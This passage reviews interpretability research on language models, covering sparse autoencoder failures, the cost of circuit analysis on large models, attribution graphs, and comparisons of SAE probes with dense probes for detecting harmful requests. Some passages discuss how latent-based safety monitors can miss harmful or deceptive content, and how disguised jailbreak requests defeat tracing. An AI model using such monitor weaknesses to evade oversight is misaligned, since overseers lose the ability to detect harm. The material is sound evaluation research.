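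Training an SAE on a small model takes little compute. Korznikov's team took about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE on a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, training one for each of the 26 layers would take 13 days. Each SAE had 73,728 latents for an activation of 2,304 numbers, so its two matrices held about 340 million weights. A full set would have 8.8 billion, more than three times as many as the model.

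Researchers can apply SAEs to large models, but nobody has shown that it is practical to build a complete dictionary of a large model's concepts. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every concept in every layer of their model would take much more compute than training the model had.

### Absorption

Even a concept that has its own latent may not fire that latent reliably. Suppose a model represents "mammal" as the direction (1, 0) and "pig" as (0, 1). A passage about a cow produces the activation (1, 0), and a passage about a pig produces (1, 1), because a pig is also a mammal. Two dictionaries reconstruct both passages perfectly:

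| | Cow passage | Pig passage | Penalty for pig passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | mammal 1, pig 0 | mammal 1, pig 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed latents | mammal 1, pig 0 | mammal 0, pig 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "pig" latent points along (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two concepts, and 1.41 times that direction is (1, 1). The "mammal" latent wrongly stays inactive for pigs. Reconstruction is just as good as with the first dictionary and the penalty is lower, so training favours the second. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that as the specific latent takes over more of the general concept, reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity loss falls, as long as the specific concept sometimes occurs.

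The resulting gaps look arbitrary. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the other 5%. Researchers detect absorption by training a linear probe for the same property. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the next step, which is to find words that the probe gets right while the main latent is silent, then check whether another latent that points in a similar direction has fired instead. The probe's success on these words shows that the activation contained the information.

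Absorption would be dangerous if a latent were used as an alarm. A developer who monitored a latent for "harmful request" could miss the kinds of harmful request that were common enough to get their own latents.

### Concepts that never get a latent

Some concepts are missing from the dictionary. This is hard to test because researchers rarely know which concepts a real model uses, but refusal is a partial exception. Arditi and colleagues found a direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes the model stop refusing, so a good dictionary should contain it, or at least a simple combination of latents equal to it.

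*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, compared two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents and the same settings, but one was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a collection made up largely of web text, and the other on 400 million tokens from conversations with chatbots.

The SAE trained on conversations had a latent that fired mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Removing that latent's direction was slightly more effective at getting the model to answer harmful requests than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the SAE trained on web text seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb". It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation SAE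 did.

The post's explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so spending a latent on them would do little to reduce the loss. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that whether a dictionary includes a concept depends closely on how often the concept occurs in the training data. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so chance may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. An SAE trained on conversations also reconstructed the refusal direction better when its activations came from a base model never trained to chat.

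The overall scores would not have revealed the problem. On conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance and the other explained 81%. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the model's real activations with even the better SAE's reconstructions, the model's average loss rose by 0.39. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, that is equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by about a third. The post also reports this as 96% of the loss "recovered", but that is relative to a very weak baseline, a model whose activations at that layer are all zero.

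An auditor may find no latent for deception either because the model doesn't represent deception or because the SAE's training text rarely involved it.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start at random values, set by a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed between training runs. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found that latents varied with the seed in three language models. They concluded that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

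*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports less discouraging results. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training didn't eliminate these rarely recurring latents, whose share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

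These figures depend on a fairly loose definition of a match. Two latents count as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, so they can be up to about 45 degrees apart. Random directions in a space this large are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the matches aren't due to chance, but some matched latents may represent related concepts rather than the same one. A stricter threshold lowers the share of latents that count as stable.

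Switching off unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely those fire. Labels for unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases or broader meanings.

The unstable latents weren't pure noise, because as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, though individual latents divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 concepts shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the plane, but any one latent in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

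This is reassuring for someone who wants to reconstruct activations, but it doesn't help someone who wants to label one latent and switch it off, because an autoencoder trained with a different random seed may not learn that latent.

### Good labels on random networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still got plausible automatic labels for the latents. As with the probes on randomised copies of BERT, the input words alone are enough to produce this result, because a latent that fires on one particular word can get an excellent label. Such a label describes the latent correctly but isn't evidence of what a model learned in training.

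Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a randomised GPT-2 and again got high label scores. But far fewer latents reappeared across seeds than for the trained GPT-2, and most were unstable. Checking a second seed would therefore have revealed a problem that the label scores missed. Stable latents can still be inaccurate, though, because training favours absorption in every run. A "mammal" latent that doesn't activate on pigs could well reappear every time.

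### Nine per cent of the true concepts

Researchers can check a dictionary against the true concepts only if they invent the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a concept. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions. They set their SAEs to have exactly 3,200 latents and use 20 at a time, based on information that nobody has for a real model. They counted a concept as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with that of some latent.

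In one version, all concepts were equally common, and the SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 concepts. In a more realistic version, the most common concept could occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Explained variance was 71%, and the original paper's best SAE recovered 297 concepts (9%), nearly all common.

The frequency of the concepts helps explain the second result. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of concepts account for about 59% of all occurrences. An SAE could get most of the way to 71% by learning those concepts and approximating the rest with mixtures. A concept that occurs once in 300,000 activations contributes almost nothing to the average error, even if it is important to a safety team.

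Frequency can't explain the first result, because every concept was equally common. The SAEs in that experiment found thousands of directions that added up to roughly the right activations but weren't the ones that had produced them. Korznikov and colleagues say this is expected given earlier mathematical results, which show that recovering a dictionary from sparse sums is computationally hard and may have no unique answer under weak assumptions.

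The test may be harder than a real model in one respect, because it crowds 20 concepts into 100 dimensions. If the concepts are equally strong and their directions are random, the other 19 interfere with the reading of any one concept at about 44% of its own strength. For 160 concepts in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be about 26%. The test may be easier in another respect, because its artificial concepts occurred independently of one another. Real concepts are correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder.

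How much an SAE recovers also depends on its design, which the 9% figure doesn't show. The version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* listed for ICML 2026 reports that three of four designs recovered 7–9%, while the fourth, TopK, recovered more. TopK's advantage disappeared in tests on real activations.

### Dictionaries that barely learn

In that second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In one, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the decoder's directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them. In the last, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined what activated each latent. If ordinary SAEs discover a model's concepts, they should do much better than all three.

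These are the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active at a time:

| Test | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept from five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
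| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the detection tests. The editing test swaps latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for instance, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Labels for the SAE with nearly fixed directions also scored within 0.03 of the fully trained SAE's 0.90.

Random directions can do this well because, among 73,728 latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the detection test picks out the best.

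The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It relies on the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline came close on all of them. The SAE with fixed directions did well at detection but badly at editing. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across several layers and models, and the trained SAEs clearly outperformed the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Training helps, but surprisingly little given that it is supposed to separate real concepts from random ones.

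Even a "nearly fixed" direction, with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept, which may be enough to be useful. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which cuts that possible overlap to about 0.3. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. So the directions' remaining freedom to move accounts for little of the performance on detection and editing.

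Korznikov and colleagues first concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In their revised paper, they conclude instead that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they add that this is not a verdict against SAEs themselves. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because the fact that a nearly random dictionary can pass a test doesn't show that the trained dictionary is also nearly random.

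### Evidence that training finds something

The work on seeds is the best available reply, although Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test the handicapped SAEs. Two dictionaries with separately drawn, fixed random directions would have essentially no latents in common. Two with nearly fixed directions would have very few, because even latents that moved as far as allowed towards the same concept would typically have a cosine of only about 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed for a match. Ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 had about half their latents in common with nearly every other run, so something in the activations must be causing separate runs to learn similar directions.

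This seems to conflict with another observation by Korznikov and colleagues. After the first 10% of training, most of their SAE's directions had hardly moved from their random starting points, although explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. Latents that stayed that close to their starting points couldn't match across seeds. The GPT-2 dictionaries were less than a quarter of the size and trained on twice as many tokens, so their directions may have moved further. If size is the reason, the very large dictionaries needed for rare concepts could be the least trustworthy. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found with 131,000 latents is consistent with this. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same SAEs.

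Gerasimov and colleagues also proposed a way to make SAEs more stable. They pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. However, researchers have to train several SAEs to produce each one they use. The method also favours latents found in many runs, so it can't recover a concept that all of them missed.

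### Matryoshka dictionaries

Other researchers have changed how SAEs are trained. A Matryoshka SAE nests a small dictionary inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself. In the earlier example, suppose the small dictionary has room for "mammal" but not for "pig". On the pig passage, the small dictionary's squared error is 1 if the "mammal" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, so training now penalizes absorption.

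The Matryoshka design is a sensible remedy for absorption, but it doesn't seem to solve the wider problem. It was among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the artificial concepts. On SynthSAEBench, a more realistic artificial dataset in which concepts are correlated and some imply others, Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.38 between true concepts and the nearest Matryoshka latents, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues did find that a related nested design cut the share of unstable latents from about 10% to 3%, while explaining slightly less variance.

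Choosing between such designs requires tests that can distinguish them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the tests in *SAEBench*, which Chanin had helped to create. On artificial data, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on a concept-detection test, although the average match between their latents and the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In another test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the latents for gender. This test ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true concepts, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

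Chanin then trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that could confidently be distinguished from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, each seed produced a different winner, so a team that ran the comparison once could easily have reported the wrong variant as best. The most reliable detection test used 113 datasets instead of the standard five, and even it did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

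## Does circuit analysis scale to large models?

Circuit analysis tries to show how a model combines concepts to produce an answer, which even a perfect dictionary of those concepts wouldn't reveal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known example, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The model has 117 million weights and 144 attention heads.

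The answer should be Mary, the indirect object, not John, the subject. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured the gap as the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

### Patching one head at a time

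To find the heads that produce this preference, they used a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as Anna, Peter and Lisa, and save every head's output. No name repeats in this sentence, so the saved outputs lack the information that the task requires.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved one. Hold the other heads at their original values, so that the change can't reach the prediction through them.
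4. Record how far the logit difference falls, average this over many sentences, and move on to the next head.

Wang and colleagues call this path patching because step 3 limits the route a change can take. In ordinary activation patching, the later heads recompute their outputs, so the result mixes a head's direct effect with its effects through other heads.

A few heads near the end of the network, which attended to "Mary" and copied the name into the prediction, caused large drops. The team then worked back towards the input in stages, first replacing the outputs of earlier heads only where they fed into the copying heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the copying heads output the remaining name.

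On its own, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when the team switched off all the copying heads in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore underrate any component that has a backup. The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Switching off any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but switching them all off left the model unable to do the task.

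The team used the circuit to predict that if the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John left it at 0.4%. The prediction could easily have failed, so this is good evidence that the circuit describes something real, but weaker evidence that it is useful. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and Orgad and colleagues rate the work low on both concreteness and validation and treat it as groundwork for others.

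### The cost on a larger model

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, which makes 5,120 heads. There are 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 ways to choose two different layers, and 64 × 64 = 4,096 ways to pick a head from each, so about 12.9 million pairs of heads could be connected. Testing each head or pair takes one run of the model per prompt. With 128 prompts, the totals are:

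| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 5,120 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 12,943,360 |
| Runs to patch every head | 18,432 | 655,360 |
| Runs to patch every pair | 1.2 million | 1.66 billion |

Each run of Chinchilla also takes about 600 times as much computation. If the prompts are 100 tokens long, patching every pair would take roughly 4% as much computation as training the model did. That estimate covers a single task, excludes the feed-forward blocks, and doesn't treat token positions separately.

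Working backwards from the output takes far less compute, because each stage tests only connections into heads researchers have already found. On Chinchilla, a stage would need at most 5,120 runs per prompt for each group of target heads. But if researchers overlook a head at one stage, they won't look for its inputs at the next.

### What the shortcuts give up

Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program starts at the output and tries removing each connection in turn. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the program leaves that connection out. On a task where GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence with a later year, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

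This saves human time, but it still takes about one run per connection. The result depends on the threshold and the order in which the program tries connections. The program also tended to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads in their circuit.

Edge attribution patching, the gradient shortcut described earlier, avoids running the model once per connection. It estimates the effect of each replacement as

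estimated effect = (saved output − original output) × gradient

with the gradient of the logit difference taken at the original output. For a list of numbers, the program multiplies item by item and adds up the results.

The gradient shortcut can miss an important head. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which a head's signal exceeds 1, and outputs zero if the signal is below 1. The signal is 0 in the original run and 3 in the saved one, so replacing it changes the neuron's output from 0 to 2. But a tiny change to a signal of 0 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the shortcut scores the head as irrelevant.

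Averaging the gradient over several points between the two signals mostly fixes this, much as integrated gradients does for input features. With five points, at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimated effect is 1.8. This takes five backward passes instead of one, which is still very few compared with millions of runs.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

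Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the manual approach to Chinchilla. They studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Researchers can't study this skill in smaller models from the same family because those models lack it. The 7-billion-weight version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 68% for the full model.

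The search took little compute. Apart from a scaling factor, a model's final scores are the sum of contributions from all its components, so the researchers could measure every component's direct contribution in a single run. They averaged these contributions over 128 prompts and found that 45 of the 5,200 heads and feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

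Understanding the 45 components was harder. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the information that guides these heads' attention into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed version should also work when random letters replace A, B, C and D. It recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so position explains part of the heads' behavior, and the rest seems specific to the usual letters.

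Lieberum and colleagues also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They left the earlier stages of the circuit mostly unexplored, including how the model works out which answer is right. They describe their results as noisy and sometimes contradictory, and the work as very labour-intensive.

The study is good evidence that researchers can locate important components in a large model with modest resources, but much weaker evidence that they can determine what those components do.

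### Scoring a circuit

Researchers who can find circuits with little compute also need to know which ones to trust. They usually score a circuit on faithfulness, measured here by how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. To calculate it, they switch off every component outside the circuit by setting its output to zero, replacing the output with an average, or copying it from another prompt.

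Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced components' outputs with zeros, perhaps because later components rely on a typical non-zero value. They used average outputs instead, taken from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original kind of sentence would have preserved the fact that one name repeats. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested such choices on several published circuits. Scores changed substantially with the replacement values, and with whether researchers switched off whole components or single connections. A figure like 87% therefore depends on the measuring procedure as well as the circuit.

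A smaller circuit can even score better on some tests. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simplified version that omits the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. The simplified circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But the simplified circuit did worse when the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed.

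That test is also hard to scale. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the team sampled them. On random subsets, the circuit appeared complete. But a search designed to find bad cases found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Random sampling alone would have missed these failures, and a larger circuit has many more subsets in which they could go undetected.

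*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that, for many natural definitions of a circuit, no efficient method can find one in every network, under standard assumptions in computer science. This includes finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Even approximate answers are often out of reach, though some easier goals are feasible, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one indispensable component. Like the impossibility theorem for feature attribution, these results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. A fast search still needs evidence that it is accurate on the model being studied.

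Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built the benchmark *MIB* (2025) to provide this kind of evidence. It compares methods on four tasks, including indirect object identification and multiple-choice questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It scores circuits of various sizes on how well they perform the task and how closely they match the full model. A circuit that omits attention heads that hurt task performance can therefore score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

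Gradient-based shortcuts and methods that learn which components to keep found the best circuits, which is encouraging for scale because the shortcuts take little compute. In the benchmark's second part, methods have to locate a variable that the model uses, such as the position of the right answer. Methods that train on labelled examples did best at this, and sparse autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary neurons. But the largest model tested has about a ninth of Chinchilla's weights, and researchers chose every task because they already had a good idea of how a model might do it.

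### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are also coarse units, since one head may serve different functions in different contexts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) instead traces connections between learned latents. Its method explains how a model produced one token on one prompt.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it reads. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. This makes the resulting graphs much shorter, but a latent in the first layer of an 80-layer model would need 80 sets of output weights, and the average latent would need about 40.

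Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had three times as many latents but a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

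The team then adapts the replacement to the prompt under study. It copies the original model's attention patterns and adds error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the output it was meant to reproduce. The adapted version matches the original exactly on that prompt only because of these error nodes. The graph has a node for each active latent, input token, error and likely output. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the edges into a latent add up to its total input. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace a path back past one.

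Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the nodes with little influence on the output. The default settings reduced one graph to 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the important input the graph accounts for. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87. Researchers then group related latents by hand into supernodes.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" through a group of "Texas" latents to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this path by suppressing the Texas latents in the original model and activating California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is better evidence than changes in other latents, because the intervention method guarantees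 some of the latent changes.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the figure hard to quantify, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also acknowledge that the examples they published are the successes, and that each captures only a small part of the mechanism.

The method consistently fails on computations that depend on where the model attends, because it copies attention patterns without explaining them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer to the letter "B" in the question but didn't show how the model had selected 1945. Lieberum and colleagues had learned more about this kind of question two years earlier by studying attention heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature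 Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the original papers, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

The other main failure is more worrying for safety, because transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, and people who attack models tend to write such text. When Claude refused a malware request that had scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

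Larger dictionaries don't fix every problem either. Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in both the adapted replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. The effects agreed fairly well one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. The effects differed greatly in size, and this gap was wider for larger dictionaries, even though they reconstructed activations more accurately.

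### Hours per token

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that it takes a person a few hours to understand one circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single output token. At three hours per graph, a 1,000-token answer would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Most tokens aren't worth explaining, but someone has to choose which ones to study. Anthropic has since released tools that generate graphs for open models, so researchers don't have to write the software themselves, but they still have to interpret the results.

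In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues reported that no automated method they had tried could group latents well enough for all their purposes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the latents and asked it to group the latents. On automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people. It produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas.

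This is an easy test, because the missing step is a named place that researchers know in advance. A language model that reads only descriptions will also repeat any mistakes in them, and Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several latents even for simple addition. Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text and had another language model pick out those worth a person's attention. They present this as a proof of concept. Its value will depend on how many of the selected graphs experiments on the original model confirm.

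*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. Its pipeline uses gradients to select the important features, then groups those with similar inputs and effects. A language model describes each group, and the pipeline checks the description. Such a system could reduce the time a person spends on a graph from hours to the time it takes to read a summary.

Interpretability agents are difficult to score because the circuits with known answers have been widely discussed, so an agent could score well by reciting them from memory without examining the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including the copying heads and the heads that suppress the repeated name. GPT-5 gives the "canonical heads" from earlier publications and credits the original work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked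 at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A fair test would need unpublished circuits, or models altered so that the published answer is wrong.

### Training models that are easier to trace

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the tracing method. In the sparsest of their small models, about 99.9% of the weights are zero.

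The team found each circuit by removing as many components as possible while keeping performance on a simple programming task. One task was to close a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In that circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred and another records which kind. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

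Making a model's weights sparser reduces its ability if its size stays the same. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, a model that normally costs $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

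Companies are unlikely to pay that much for a product, so the team also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned connections that translate between their activations. Early results suggest researchers could use the sparse model to study the ordinary one. They would still have to check each circuit in the ordinary model, because the sparse model, like Anthropic's replacement model, might reach the same answer in a different way.

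## Do white-box methods beat simpler ones when the target is known?

Researchers who can't confirm that a circuit or a dictionary matches a model's own computation can still test whether it is useful. This is easiest when they already know what they want to detect or change, because they can then score every method on the same task, including the methods an engineer would use anyway.

### Detecting harmful requests

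In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind. They tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled each request only by what the user asked for, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if clever wording got the model to answer it.

The 4,046 training examples mixed dangerous requests with ordinary instructions. Some of the dangerous requests were disguised in ways people use to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution data consisted of another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with disguises the probes had not seen in training.

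The team expected probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to do better than ordinary linear probes on the unfamiliar examples. An ordinary linear probe is "dense" because it uses all 3,584 numbers in the activation, which makes it easy to learn accidental quirks of the training data. A probe that can use only a few latents is less able to learn such quirks, and if those latents stand for real concepts such as violence or danger, it should also transfer better.

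The dense probe did better instead. The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on new examples similar to the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on the single best latent couldn't fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did almost perfectly on similar examples, but it was distinctly worse out of distribution.

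One possible reason was that the SAEs' training data didn't include the model's side of conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well.

The team also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, to see whether the reconstructions had lost anything relevant. Scores fell by only about 0.002 on familiar examples, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAEs. The 0.048 drop means ranking about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of about one in 1,000. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

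Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may lack the right ones. The dictionary may also contain latents for accidental patterns, in which case using few latents doesn't protect against picking up those patterns instead of the real signal. The team is no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have won. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to use SAEs for this job, but only weak evidence about which concepts the model has.

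The comparison also slightly favored the dense probe. While inspecting latents, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without this change, the dense probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts.

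The team considered its result disheartening but not decisive. It gave SAE research lower priority because other groups were getting similar results on other tasks.

### Gains that disappeared

The broadest of those studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. It mainly uses Gemma 2 9B. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent.

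The design imitates an engineer choosing a tool. The engineer trains five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, picks the best one using validation data, and records its score on separate test data. The engineer then repeats the process with SAE probes among the candidates. The change in test score measures how much access to SAE probes helps. Selecting on validation data also prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

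With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit here but hoped that SAEs would help when learning was harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels at random. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

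White-box methods often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", was not limited to English.

In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach but left the ordinary probes reading only the last token, as most probes do, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to.

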